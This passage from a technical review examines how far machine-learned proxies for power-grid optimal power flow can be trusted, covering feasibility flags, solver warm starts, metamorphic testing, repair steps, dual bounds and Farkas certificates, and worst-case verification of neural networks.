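The flag did much worse in the independent benchmark. Kemabonta and colleagues counted a scenario as infeasible if Ipopt failed to solve it, which happened twice on the Texas grid and 12 times on the South Carolina grid. At the standard threshold, no version of the model flagged any Texas scenario. The released version flagged all 500 South Carolina scenarios. The version fine-tuned on 10 scenarios flagged 10 of the 12 infeasible cases but also 311 of the 488 others, and the versions with more fine-tuning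 flagged none.

The underlying scores distinguished infeasible cases from feasible ones somewhat better than the flags did. After fine-tuning on 1,000 scenarios, a randomly chosen infeasible South Carolina case had about a 78% chance of scoring worse than a randomly chosen feasible one, compared with 50% for guessing. The Texas figures rest on two cases, too few to support much of a conclusion. On this evidence, an operator cannot use the flag in place of a feasibility check.

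### Predictions as starting points for a solver

An infeasible prediction can still be useful if a solver starts from it, which is called a warm start. The solver enforces the constraints itself, so a bad prediction slows the solver down but doesn't make the final answer infeasible.

Kemabonta and colleagues started Ipopt from model predictions on 50 scenarios per grid. On the South Carolina grid, predictions from the most fine-tuned model made Ipopt 1.55 times as fast on average. Starting from a DC solution made it 1.48 times as fast, and starting from the correct answer 1.49 times, so there was little room for a better prediction to help. The released model's predictions made Ipopt almost four times slower. On the Texas grid, the most fine-tuned model gave a speedup of 1.12 times, which was not statistically significant and was smaller than the 1.17 times from a DC solution.

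These speedups exclude the time needed to make the prediction. On the Texas grid, the warm start cut the median solve time by just under a second, from 6.63 to 5.66 seconds, but GridSFM took 1.32 seconds to make a prediction on the same kind of processor, so the total time increased. The warm start might save time overall on a graphics processor, where the network runs much faster.

Microsoft reports that GridSFM gives an average speedup of 1.45 times across its 54 grids, compared with 1.02 times for a DC start. It has also published a figure of 1.66 times, with GridSFM helping on 41 of the 54 grids.

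Bhan and colleagues report larger gains for the newer design, but they count solver iterations instead of seconds. With 100 fine-tuning scenarios, the design reduced Ipopt's iterations by a factor of 7.6 on a 2,000-bus Texas grid and 3.3 on a 10,000-bus grid. On a 6,470-bus grid it made almost no difference. A DC start already gave a factor of 4.1 on the Texas grid, so the learned model improved on that by less than a factor of two. Ipopt needed a median of 26 iterations to confirm the solution even when it started there, compared with 69 from GridSFM's prediction and about 232 from a standard start.

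### Different answers to the same problem

Bus numbers have no physical meaning, so renumbering the buses should change only the labels on the answer. Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026), in *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, tested three grid models with 13 changes of this kind. Others included reordering the rows of the table of lines and splitting one load into two halves at the same bus. This is metamorphic testing, which checks how a program's outputs relate to each other when the correct output is unknown or takes a lot of computation to find. Nair and colleagues did run Ipopt on both versions of each problem, though, to confirm that the change had left the optimal cost the same.

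Across five grids, Microsoft's GridSFM-Open failed each of the 13 tests at least once. LUMINA, a model from Argonne National Laboratory, failed nine. On a 14-bus grid, renumbering the buses changed one of GridSFM-Open's reactive-power predictions by 30 Mvar, and reordering the table of lines changed one by 60 Mvar. Microsoft did not design GridSFM-Open for grids this small, but both failures also occurred on grids of at least 500 buses.

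Much of the problem comes from the models' design rather than their training, because copies with random weights failed nearly the same tests. For example, GridSFM's code used bus numbers to assign a plus or minus sign to each line in a loop. When Nair and colleagues used the line's stored direction instead, the 30 Mvar discrepancy shrank to rounding error. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and after fixing both the renumbering and reordering problems, they could rule out that feasibility had worsened by more than 10% on only two of four grids.

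Two different answers to one AC problem could both be optimal, so the predictions were also checked for feasibility. None of the 7,140 passed. Each had at least one bus where the real or reactive power was off by more than 51 MW or Mvar. These predictions include those from six runs of models with random weights, which nobody would expect to pass, as well as those from the two released models. The repair experiments provide separate evidence on the trained models, as no GridSFM or LUMINA prediction came within 10 MW and 10 Mvar at every bus.

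### Whether more training data helps

More training data makes predictions more accurate, but it doesn't reduce every constraint violation at the same rate. Liu, He and Chen, in *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow*, trained neural networks on 100 to 40,000 solved cases of a 118-bus grid. With the AC model, the extra data reduced the average error in generator output from 2.94% to 0.27%. The worst line overload in each case, averaged over the test cases, fell by 95%, but the worst violation of a reactive-power limit fell by only 18%, from 31.4 to 25.7 Mvar.

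An accurate model can still fail the feasibility checks because the cheapest dispatch is usually at some of the grid's limits. On the two-bus grid, the cheapest dispatch loads the line to exactly 100 MW, its limit. If a model's errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, it will overload the line in half of all cases, whether its typical error is 5 MW or 0.5 MW. Greater accuracy makes the overloads smaller but not less frequent, so it helps the model pass only when the overloads become small enough to fall within the check's tolerance.

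Reactive power is also very sensitive to voltage. On the two-bus line, raising the voltage at A by 1% changes the reactive power leaving A by about 10 Mvar. This sensitivity can't fully explain the 18% figure, because the average voltage error fell by 92% over the same range of data. Liu and colleagues point to the training objective, which rewards closeness to the solver's answer but doesn't penalize breaking limits. They also trained a physics-informed network with such a penalty. With 40,000 cases and equally long training, it cut the reactive violations from 25.7 to 9.1 Mvar, but its error in generator output was four times as large.

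Their results for the DC model are harder to interpret. The average error fell to 0.14%, but the worst violation of a generator limit stayed at about 640 MW regardless of the amount of data. A mismatch between the limits used for scoring and those behind the training cases seems a more likely cause than the linear approximation, which they suggest. They scored these dispatches against the generator limits directly, and a dispatch so close to a feasible one could hardly exceed a limit by 640 MW. If the limits did differ, we can learn little about learned models from the 640 MW figure.

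### Correcting the dispatch with power-flow results

Models that are reliable under ordinary conditions can fail when conditions change. In *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, Afrin and Ardakanian (2026) trained three models on a 14-bus grid with each load within 10% of its usual value. They tested each model on 1,000 cases under each of five conditions, using a power-flow solver to check the predicted settings. The table shows the share of dispatches that were feasible before any correction.

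| Condition | DeepOPF | Physics-informed network | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Load shifted between regions | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

FSNet did much better than the other two, probably because it searches for a feasible answer when it is used.

Afrin and Ardakanian then added a correction step for dispatches that fail the check. The software measures how far the power-flow solution exceeds each limit and calculates how each generator setting affects the total violation. It adjusts the settings to reduce the violation, solves the power flow again, and repeats this up to 40 times. With this step, all three models reached 100% in all five conditions. The average time per case was between 64 and 70 milliseconds, compared with 220 milliseconds for the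 conventional solver.

The correction does not account for cost, but the final dispatches cost only 1% to 10% more on average than the best result from running the solver from five different starting points. A single solver run averaged 13% more than that best result, so the learned models were not at a disadvantage on cost. The main limitation is that the method has not been tested on larger grids. The search is also not guaranteed to find a feasible point within its 40 attempts.

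### Building the constraints into the model

Some developers build part of a solver into the learned model. *Loop-OPF* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) does this for the DC model. Each layer of its neural network carries out one step of a standard optimization method, which raises a penalty on every limit the current dispatch breaks and then adjusts the dispatch. Training changes only the step sizes. If the process converges, the result is feasible and optimal however well the training went, because it solves the original problem. A line outage changes only the input data, so the developers don't need to retrain the model.

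The guarantee does not cover a run that stops early. In the main tests, which allowed at most 600 steps, the worst line overload averaged 0.32% of the line's rating on a 9,241-bus grid and 1.37% on a 1,354-bus grid. A competing model without the guarantee did better on the smaller grid, averaging 0.25%.

Chehade and Zhu also tested whether one dispatch for a 300-bus grid would stay within limits after any of 32 line outages. Loop-OPF's dispatches did so in every test case. Dispatches from two ordinary learned models did so in 1.4% and 15.7% of cases. A separate repair step made both models' dispatches secure, at an extra cost of at least 0.39%.

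Training cut the number of steps needed on the 300-bus grid from about 4,096 to 2,048. The reported time per step is 1.55 to 1.95 milliseconds, so 2,048 steps take 3 to 4 seconds. Gurobi averaged 13 milliseconds for a 300-bus grid in Van Hentenryck's tests of a slightly different problem. Loop-OPF may therefore be better suited to solving many cases in parallel than to a single dispatch.

Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, start with a DC solution from a conventional solver. Their network predicts how to change the generator outputs and which voltages to set. Ipopt then searches for a low-cost AC-feasible point close to that prediction. In 100 test cases on the 9,241-bus grid, the results satisfied every constraint and cost 0.07% more than Ipopt's own solutions. They took 5 seconds each instead of 8.

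Replacing the final optimization with a power-flow solver cut the time to 0.2 seconds, 40 times faster than Ipopt. The cost gap rose to 0.60%, and some generators exceeded their reactive-power limits. The worst violation averaged 0.66 per unit, or 66 Mvar. Chen, Knueven and Jones also correctly describe the average violation as on the order of 0.0001, but that average includes thousands of limits that the dispatch satisfies easily, and an operator needs to know the worst violation. The worst violation stayed about the same when they removed single lines from the grid, although they left out the 11% to 13% of outages for which the DC problem had no optimal solution or the power-flow equations were numerically unstable.

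### How much speed is left after repair

Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees*, warn that repairing a network's output can cancel its speed advantage. In the 9,241-bus results, predicting a dispatch and checking it with a power-flow solver took 0.2 seconds, but guaranteeing feasibility required Ipopt again, which removed most of the speedup. Repair can still be much faster than a full solve. On the 10,000-bus grid, Ipopt turned 90% of GridSFM's predictions into feasible dispatches within 45 iterations, while solving 90% of the cases from scratch took 295. At about half a second per iteration, repair took roughly 22 seconds instead of two and a half minutes.

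Ajeyemi and colleagues avoid a separate repair step by repeatedly updating the settings with measurements or power-flow results. They prove a bound on how far their method can exceed the constraints, so an operator can tighten the constraints by that amount in advance. They tested it on a 93-node local distribution network, which is far smaller than a transmission grid.

An operator can also skip repair and send every failed case to a conventional solver. The average time then depends mostly on how often the model fails. Suppose the prediction and check take 0.2 seconds and the solver takes 8 seconds, as on the 9,241-bus grid. If 24.1% of cases fail, the average is 0.2 + 0.241 × 8 = 2.1 seconds, nearly four times faster than solving every case. If every case fails, as on the South Carolina grid, the average is 8.2 seconds, which is slower than using the solver alone.

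## What proves that a feasible dispatch is close to the cheapest one?

A feasibility test checks a single dispatch, but a dispatch is optimal only if no other feasible dispatch costs less. On the two-bus grid, the learned proxy's proposal of 95 MW from A and 55 MW from B passes every feasibility test and costs $4,650 an hour. Even if an operator tried a million other dispatches without finding a cheaper one, a cheaper one could still exist. To prove that the proposal is close to the cheapest, the operator needs a proven lower limit on the cost of every feasible dispatch. If that limit were $4,500 an hour, for example, the proposal would cost at most $150 an hour more than the cheapest feasible dispatch.

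### A lower limit from trial prices

Choose any price a for power at bus A and any price b for power at bus B. In a feasible dispatch, power balances at both buses, so f − p_A and 150 − p_B − f are both zero. Adding a times the first and b times the second therefore leaves the cost unchanged:

```
cost = 20 p_A + 50 p_B + a (f − p_A) + b (150 − p_B − f)
     = 150 b + (20 − a) p_A + (50 − b) p_B + (a − b) f
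```

In the second line, each unknown has a term to itself. Now ignore the balance constraints and give each unknown whichever value within its own limits makes its term smallest. The values in a feasible dispatch also lie within those limits, so its cost cannot be lower than the result:

```
bound = 150 b + min (20 − a) p_A    over    0 ≤ p_A ≤ 200
              + min (50 − b) p_B    over    0 ≤ p_B ≤ 200
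              + min (a − b) f       over −100 ≤ f ≤ 100
```

Each term reaches its minimum at one end of its variable's range, so computing that minimum takes one multiplication. At prices of 20 and 50, both generator terms are zero and the line term is −30 × 100 = −3,000. The bound is 7,500 − 3,000 = $4,500, and no feasible dispatch can cost less. This is a dual bound, and the prices a and b are dual variables. The proposal's duality gap is its cost minus the bound, which is $150, or 3.3% of the bound.

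Klamkin and colleagues also divide the gap by the bound when they certify a percentage. The lowest possible cost is unknown but cannot be below the bound, so dividing by the bound can overstate the waste but never understate it.

Other trial prices give other bounds:

| Price at A | Price at B | Dual bound | Proven limit on the proposal's excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $50 | $4,500 | 3.3% |
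| $20 | $48 | $4,400 | 5.7% |
| $20 | $55 | $3,750 | 24% |
| $20 | $20 | $3,000 | 55% |
| $20 | $100 | −$3,000 | none |

All five bounds are true, although the last is useless. Bad prices can loosen the bound but cannot make it false, so the operator doesn't have to trust whoever supplied them. However, the operator's own software must evaluate the formula, because a finished number supplied by someone else isn't proof of a bound.

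The lower bound applies only to feasible dispatches, so the feasibility check is still necessary. The dispatch of 105 and 45 MW costs $4,350, which is below the $4,500 bound, so its duality gap is negative. A feasible dispatch cannot have a negative gap, so this one must violate a constraint.

### Weak duality

The same argument works for any linear program. Write the unknowns as a vector x with costs c, lower limits l and upper limits u, and write the equality constraints as K x = h. For any vector y of dual variables, one per constraint:

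```
cᵀx  =  hᵀy + (c − Kᵀy)ᵀx                            because K x = h
     ≥  hᵀy + Σ_j min { r_j x_j : l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j }    where r = c − Kᵀy
```

The right-hand side of the second line is the dual bound. In it, r_j is the reduced cost of unknown j, which is its cost minus a credit at the trial prices. For generator A it is 20 − a. Weak duality is the result that no dual bound exceeds the cost of any feasible point. An inequality constraint, such as a minimum amount of reserve, can also have a dual variable, but the variable's sign is restricted because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

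The limits l and u matter. *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions* (Dvorak and Kolmogorov, 2024) gives an example without upper limits, in which the task is to find the cheapest lunch of rice and lentils with at least 30 g of protein and 700 kcal. A kilogram of rice costs €0.92 and contains 27 g of protein and 1,300 kcal. A kilogram of lentils costs €1.75 and contains 90 g and 1,150 kcal. Suppose we price protein at €0.014 a gram and energy at €0.0004 a kilocalorie. The nutrients in a kilogram are then worth €0.898 for rice and €1.72 for lentils, so both foods cost more than their nutrients are worth. Any lunch that meets both requirements must therefore cost at least 30 × 0.014 + 700 × 0.0004 = €0.70. The cheapest one costs €0.714.

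If we raise the price of protein to €0.02, the same sum gives €0.88, which is not a valid lower bound. At that price the nutrients in a kilogram of lentils are worth €2.26, more than the lentils cost, so lentils have a negative reduced cost. The quantity of lentils has no upper limit, so the minimum in the formula is minus infinity and the correct bound is useless. When some unknowns have no limits, the software must either include these infinite terms or confirm that the dual variables are admissible, meaning that they produce no such terms.

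In economic dispatch, every generator and line has limits, but the voltage angles usually don't, so in a model with angles the dual variables would have to cancel every angle term exactly. The PTDF version avoids this problem because it has no angles. If line limits are soft, the size of an overload has no upper limit either, so each line's dual variable must stay between plus and minus the penalty per megawatt. The software can enforce this by clipping values to that range.

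### Strong duality and complementary slackness

If a linear program has an optimal solution, some choice of dual variables gives a bound exactly equal to the least cost. On the two-bus grid, the prices 20 and 50 give such a bound. This result is called strong duality. Weak duality alone doesn't guarantee that even the best bound is close to the least cost. Dantzig and von Neumann first discussed strong duality in connection with zero-sum games, and Gale, Kuhn and Tucker treated it in 1951. Dvorak and Kolmogorov have since proved it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

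Finding the best dual variables is itself a linear program, called the dual problem. Conventional solvers get their dual variables by solving it along with the original problem.

Weak duality also shows where a gap comes from. Subtracting the bound from the cost leaves one term for each unknown, and none of the terms can be negative:

```
cost − bound  =  Σ_j ( r_j x_j − min { r_j x_j : l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j } )
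```

The gap is zero only if every term is zero. An unknown with a positive reduced cost must then be at its lower limit, and one with a negative reduced cost must be at its upper limit, so an unknown strictly between its limits must have a reduced cost of zero. These conditions are called complementary slackness, and MOSEK's *Linear Optimization*, part of the manual for a commercial solver, treats them as equivalent to a zero duality gap.

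In the cheapest dispatch of the two-bus grid, both generators are between their limits, so their reduced costs must be zero, which gives prices of $20 and $50 a megawatt-hour. The line's reduced cost is then 20 − 50 = −30, which is negative, as it should be for a line at its upper limit. In the proxy's proposal, the line carries only 95 MW, 5 MW below that limit. The unused capacity is worth $30 a megawatt-hour, so the line's term is 30 × 5 = $150, which is the whole gap.

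Even when nobody has supplied dual variables, complementary slackness can also show that a dispatch is not optimal. In the proposal of 95 and 55 MW, the generators' outputs are again optimal only at prices of 20 and 50, but the line is below its limit, so the prices at its two ends must be equal. No prices meet both conditions, so the proposal is not optimal. This test doesn't measure how much money the proposal wastes. A learned dispatch is almost never exactly optimal, so the operator needs dual variables to find out whether it is close enough.

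### The cost of checking a dual bound

Evaluating the bound on a large grid takes about as much work as checking feasibility. In the PTDF version, there is one dual variable λ for the balance of total supply and demand, and one dual variable π for each line. The reduced costs of the generators are:

```
r = c − λ − (Φ A_g)ᵀ π
```

Φ is the table of PTDFs, and A_g records which bus each generator is connected to. The feasibility check multiplies Φ A_g by the generator outputs to get their contribution to each line's flow. The bound multiplies the transpose of the same matrix by the lines' dual variables to get one number for each generator. Each product takes 23.2 million multiplications on the 9,241-bus grid. The bound's remaining terms take a few more multiplications per line and generator, since the software can reuse the loads' contribution to the flows from the feasibility check.

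At the speed assumed earlier for one processor core, computing the bound takes about 10 milliseconds, the same as the feasibility check. An operator who has the dual variables can therefore check optimality as quickly as feasibility, but a plain learned dispatch does not include them.

An operator could take the dual variables from an earlier solver run. Demand affects only the term hᵀy, so old dual variables still give a valid lower bound when demand changes. On the two-bus grid, prices of 20 and 50 still give the exact minimum, $5,000, if demand rises to 160 MW. If demand falls to 90 MW, generator A can serve everyone for $1,800, but the old prices give a lower bound of only $1,500. Researchers also train networks to predict dual variables for each new case.

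### Solving again instead of checking

The operator can also ignore the proposal and solve the problem directly. Economic dispatch in the DC model is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A certificate therefore only saves time on a problem that is already manageable. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for AC feasibility.

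How much time checking saves depends on the solver. Klamkin and colleagues report that a conventional solver would take 711 seconds to solve 240,000 cases of the 9,241-bus grid on 24 processors, assuming the work was divided perfectly. That is about 0.07 seconds of processor time per case, excluding the time to build the model. Checking both feasibility and the dual bound would take about 0.02 seconds on one core, so checking is only three or four times faster than solving. The earlier ratio of roughly a hundred was for checking feasibility alone, on a problem with reserve requirements that took the solver 0.9 seconds.

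For a single dispatch, the operator may as well solve the problem and get the true minimum. Certificates, like the proxies themselves, are more useful for large batches of simulations.

Solving again also means trusting the solver, but very little trust is needed if the solver returns its dual variables. A short separate program can use them to evaluate the bound without relying on how the solver works.

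### Proving that no feasible dispatch exists

Sometimes we need to check a claim that demand cannot be met at all. A feasible dispatch would disprove the claim. Dual variables can prove it, but failing to find a feasible dispatch does not.

In the earlier case, generator B can produce at most 40 MW and the line limit is hard. Bus B needs p_B + f = 150, but the two limits add up to only 140. This proves that no dispatch is feasible, whatever generator A does.

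Farkas' lemma, a theorem from the 1890s, guarantees that a proof of this kind always exists for linear constraints. In the form given by Andersen (2013), in *How to use Farkas’ lemma to say something important*, the constraints K x = h, x ≥ 0 have no solution exactly when some vector y satisfies:

```
hᵀy > 0    and    Kᵀy ≤ 0
```

Such a y rules out a solution. If x were a solution, yᵀK x would equal yᵀh, which is positive. But Kᵀy has no positive entries and x has no negative ones, so yᵀK x cannot be positive. The harder half of the lemma is that such a y exists whenever there is no solution. Strong duality follows from this half. For any amount below the least cost, no solution to the constraints costs that amount or less, and the multipliers that prove this yield dual variables.

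The software that computes dual bounds can also check these certificates. With generator B limited to 40 MW, a price of 20 at A and any price b of at least 50 at B give a bound of 4,000 + 10b dollars, where 10 is the shortfall in megawatts. The bound grows without limit as b rises, so no feasible dispatch can have a finite cost.

When MOSEK finds a problem infeasible, it returns a Farkas certificate in place of the dual solution. Andersen points out that the certificate also helps with repairs. Constraints with a multiplier of zero don't contribute to the contradiction, so in the example the operator can ignore everything at bus A. Any successful repair has to invalidate the certificate. Here, the operator has to make up at least 10 MW by adding capacity at B, raising the line limit, reducing demand or combining these. One repair may not be enough, because a certificate can identify one conflict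 while others remain.

An infeasibility score, like the one GridSFM outputs for AC problems, doesn't give the operator a certificate to check. In the DC model with soft line limits and no reserve requirement, infeasibility is trivial to certify, because a feasible dispatch exists unless demand is above the generators' total capacity or below their total minimum output.

### Rounding error

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Rounding the dual variables doesn't invalidate the bound if every unknown has finite limits. A price stored as 49.9999999 instead of 50 is a slightly different trial price, and it gives a valid, slightly lower bound. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) uses this to turn a solver's approximate dual solution into an exactly valid one. The bound falls by at most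 the size of each error times the relevant limit, so it stays close to the original unless the limits are very large.

Rounding while evaluating the formula is more of a concern, because it could push the computed bound above the true one. Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming*, prevent this with directed rounding, in which the computer rounds each result in the safe direction. According to Keil's *Verified Linear Programming*, a rigorous bound for a problem of size n with finite limits takes on the order of n² operations, roughly the number of entries in the constraint matrix. It therefore takes about as much computation as the ordinary calculation.

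Rounding error in the bound is tiny in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. On the 9,241-bus grid, each generator's reduced cost involves a sum of 16,049 products, and rounding changes it by at most about two parts in a trillion of the combined size of the terms. In single precision, the worst case is about 0.1% of that size. Errors this large are unlikely, but an operator who wants to certify a gap of 0.5% should use double precision.

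Solvers can make mistakes on badly scaled problems. Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting*, tested a family of feasible linear programs from the design of experiments, and Gurobi reported every one of them as infeasible. A check in exact arithmetic would have exposed the error, since a feasible problem has no valid Farkas certificate. Their program increases its precision until it finds a feasible solution and a dual bound that differ by no more than a user-chosen amount, and confirms both using exact fractions. With that amount set to zero, the problems it solved took between one minute and four hours each.

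Solver errors are rare on ordinary problems. Hoen and Gleixner checked the decisions of the academic solver SCIP on problems with whole-number variables, which it handles by solving many linear programs. On 57 ordinary test problems, they could not justify about 40 of nearly 20 million decisions to stop exploring a branch of the search. On 50 problems chosen for their numerical difficulty, the error rate was about 27 times higher but still only 0.005%. Methods that use only fast, rounded arithmetic, mainly the safe bound, verified 94% of the decisions on the ordinary problems. That share fell to 65% on the ordinary problems with variables whose values were unlimited, and most of the remaining decisions needed an exact solver.

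Economic dispatch suits these methods well because its generators and lines have limits of moderate size. Dual bounds also extend beyond linear programs. Boyd and Vandenberghe note in *Convex Optimization* that weak duality holds for nonconvex problems, including AC dispatch, although strong duality can fail there.

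## Can a model be certified once, before it is used?

A dual bound certifies one dispatch for one set of demands. An operator might prefer worst-case verification, which certifies the model itself before it is used, with a proof that covers every set of demands it could face. The verifier sets a range for each demand and looks for the input within those ranges that gives the model's largest constraint violation or largest optimality gap. If the largest gap were 1%, the operator would not need to check the cost of individual answers.

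Testing on samples cannot prove this. A grid with 99 loads has about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations in which every load is at its minimum or maximum, while a test set contains perhaps 100,000 cases.

### A worst case on the two-bus grid

Suppose demand d at bus B can be anything from 90 to 180 MW, and a learned proxy follows this rule:

```
p_A = d − 1.1 × max(0, d − 100)
p_B = d − p_A
```

The rule would be exactly right with 1 in place of 1.1. With 1.1, it gives the familiar proposal of 95 and 55 MW at a demand of 150 MW. When demand exceeds 100 MW, generator A produces too little by a tenth of the excess, and each missing megawatt costs an extra $30 an hour. The gap is therefore 3 × (d − 100) dollars an hour. It is largest at 180 MW, where the proxy's dispatch costs $6,240 an hour and the cheapest costs $6,000, so the worst-case gap is $240 an hour.

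This proxy has a single neuron, the max(0, …) term, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Nobody can find the worst case by hand for a network with hundreds of neurons in several layers.

### Encoding the network for a solver

An optimization solver can find it if the verifier writes the trained network as a set of constraints. The weighted sums are already linear. For a neuron with input y, known to lie between a negative number L and a positive number U, the output z needs four inequalities and one yes/no variable b:

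```
z ≥ 0         z ≤ U b
z ≥ y         z ≤ y − L (1 − b)         b = 0 or 1
```

If b is 0, the top line forces z to be 0, and y cannot be positive. If b is 1, the bottom line forces z to equal y, and y cannot be negative. Either way, z equals max(0, y). The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

Solvers handle the yes/no variables by branch and bound. The solver first lets b take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easier and gives an upper bound on the worst case. In the example, L is −10 and U is 80. At a demand of 100 MW, a fractional b allows z to be as high as 8.9, although the neuron outputs 0, and the upper bound is $293. The solver then splits the problem in two. The largest gap is zero with b fixed at 0 and $240 with b fixed at 1, which proves that the worst case is $240.

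A large network can need an enormous number of splits, so the solver may run out of time. It then returns the worst input it has found and the lowest upper bound it has proved. The true worst case lies between the value at that input and the bound.

### From broken limits to excess cost

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis first applied this encoding to networks that classify whether a grid's operating state is secure. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) extended it to proxies for DC dispatch on seven grids of 9 to 300 buses, where each load could vary separately between 60% and 100% of its maximum. On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload in 100,000 sampled cases was 15.6 MW, but the solver found inputs that caused an overload of 511 MW. The worst violation of a generator limit was 149 MW in the samples, while the solver found one of 998 MW, nearly a quarter of the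 grid's maximum demand. On the 57-bus grid, however, the solver proved that no demand in this range would overload a line.

If a neuron was always on, or always off, in all the sampled cases, Venzke and colleagues fixed it in that state, which removed more than half of the yes/no variables from the encoding. This weakens these guarantees because the search then excludes any input that would switch such a neuron, so the true worst case could be higher than the reported one.

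Verifying cost is harder because the least possible cost also changes with demand. The solver searches for the demands that maximize the gap between the learned dispatch's cost and the least possible cost, and a second optimization inside the first finds the cheapest dispatch for those demands. Venzke and colleagues replaced the inner problem with its optimality conditions, including complementary slackness, which takes an extra yes/no variable for each limit. The 118-bus case took about 26 minutes, and the 162- and 300-bus cases did not finish in three hours. The worst gap on the 118-bus grid was only 1.6% of the cost at full load. But the same networks could break a generator limit by 998 MW, and a dispatch can appear cheaper when it breaks limits.

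Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, used the same approach to compare ways of training a proxy. On the 162-bus grid, they compared an ordinary network with four whose training penalized broken limits or other departures from the optimality conditions. All five had average gaps below 1%, but their worst-case gaps were between 45% and 69%. The network trained on all the optimality conditions had the smallest worst-case overload, 475 MW compared with 1,224 MW for the ordinary network, but also the largest worst-case gap. The worst-case results show differences that the averages hide, but a developer choosing between these models would still have to decide whether overloads or optimality gaps matter more.

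### Dropping the inner problem

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, showed that the inner optimization is unnecessary. The two versions of the problem differ only in which dispatches y the solver may compare with the proxy's:

```
maximize   cost(proxy(d)) − cost(y)

bilevel:   over d in the range, with y a cheapest dispatch for d
compact:   over d in the range, with y any feasible dispatch for d
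```

They prove that the two versions have the same maximum. The compact version allows every pair (d, y) that the bilevel version allows, so its maximum cannot be lower. In any pair that attains the compact maximum, y must be a cheapest dispatch for d, because swapping in a cheaper one would increase the difference. The bilevel version therefore allows that pair too, so the two maxima are equal.

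In the two-bus example at 180 MW, the solver can compare the proxy's cost of $6,240 with the cost of generating 90 MW from each generator. That dispatch costs $6,300, so the gap is −$60. The true optimum of 100 and 80 MW gives a larger gap because it costs less, so maximizing the gap already selects the cheapest alternative.

The proof doesn't use duality, so it also covers problems with yes/no decisions. Chen and colleagues showed this on the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. For dispatch, the main benefit is a smaller program. On a 1,354-bus grid, the compact version has 1,353 yes/no variables after the solver's automatic simplification, compared with 7,281 for the bilevel version.

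### Results on grids of up to 1,354 buses

The proxy in these experiments has a repair layer and soft line limits, so the cost gap includes penalties for overloads. Within the input range, all loads rise or fall together by up to a chosen percentage, and each load also varies separately by up to 5% of its reference value. The widest range, with a common change of up to 20%, matches the proxy's training data.

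Chen and colleagues gave Gurobi 16 processor threads and six hours per case. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Buses | Common load change | Time | Largest gap found | Proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | ±20% | 0.5 s | $3,837 | $3,837 |
| 118 | ±20% | 59 s | $69,109 | $69,109 |
| 300 | ±2% | 421 s | $572,464 | $572,464 |
| 300 | ±5% | 10,508 s | $651,164 | $651,164 |
| 300 | ±20% | over 6 h | $582,808 | $9.29 million |
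| 1,354 | none | over 6 h | $380,758 | $26.0 million |
| 1,354 | ±20% | over 6 h | $578,732 | $235.8 million |

On the 300-bus grid, widening the common change from 2% to 5% made the solver take 25 times as long. The solver finished none of the 1,354-bus cases, even when the loads could vary only separately. In the widest 1,354-bus case, the guaranteed upper bound on the gap is about 400 times the largest gap found. The true worst case could be anywhere between the two, so an operator learns very little from this guarantee.

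The largest gap found can also understate the worst case when the solver doesn't finish. On the 300-bus grid, the ±20% range contains the ±5% range, so the worst case in the wider range must be at least the $651,164 found in the narrower one. A six-hour search of the wider range found only $582,808.

### Finding bad inputs with gradients

Chen and colleagues also built a faster search that finds inputs with a large gap but doesn't prove an upper limit on the gap. It starts from a set of demands and calculates how a small change in each one would affect the gap. It then moves the demands in the direction that increases the gap fastest, brings any that have left the allowed range back into it, and repeats.

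The gap depends on the least possible cost, and computing that cost exactly would take a new solver run at every step. The search instead estimates it from 50,000 solved cases. The dual variables of each solved case give a lower bound on the least cost at any other demand d, and the estimate is the highest of these bounds. On the two-bus grid, two solved cases are enough. A case with 90 MW of demand gives a bound of 20d, one with 150 MW gives 50d − 3,000, and the higher of the two equals the least cost everywhere in the range. On a large grid, the estimate can fall below the least cost and so overstate the gap. Computing the true gap at the final demands takes one more solve.

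With a common change of 1% on the 300-bus grid, the search took 7 seconds to find a gap of $562,348, which is 99.7% of the proven maximum. Gurobi needed 115 seconds to find one as large. In the widest 1,354-bus case, the search found $571,253 in 76 seconds, while Gurobi, starting from the reference demands, had reached only $359,722 after six hours. (The 1,354-bus gaps in the table come from runs in which Gurobi started from the search's result.)

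But the search can greatly underestimate the worst case. On the 118-bus grid with a common change of 20%, it stopped at $6,049, less than a tenth of the true value. A developer can use the search to show that a proxy is bad, but a small result doesn't show that the proxy is good.

### Faster bounds with α,β-CROWN

For some properties, specialized verification programs can prove ceilings much faster than a general solver. Dispatch researchers most often use α,β-CROWN, which encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines and carries these lines through the network, layer by layer. This gives two linear functions of the network's inputs, one that is never below the network's output and one that is never above it. The extremes of a linear function are easy to calculate, because each extreme occurs with every input at one end of its range.

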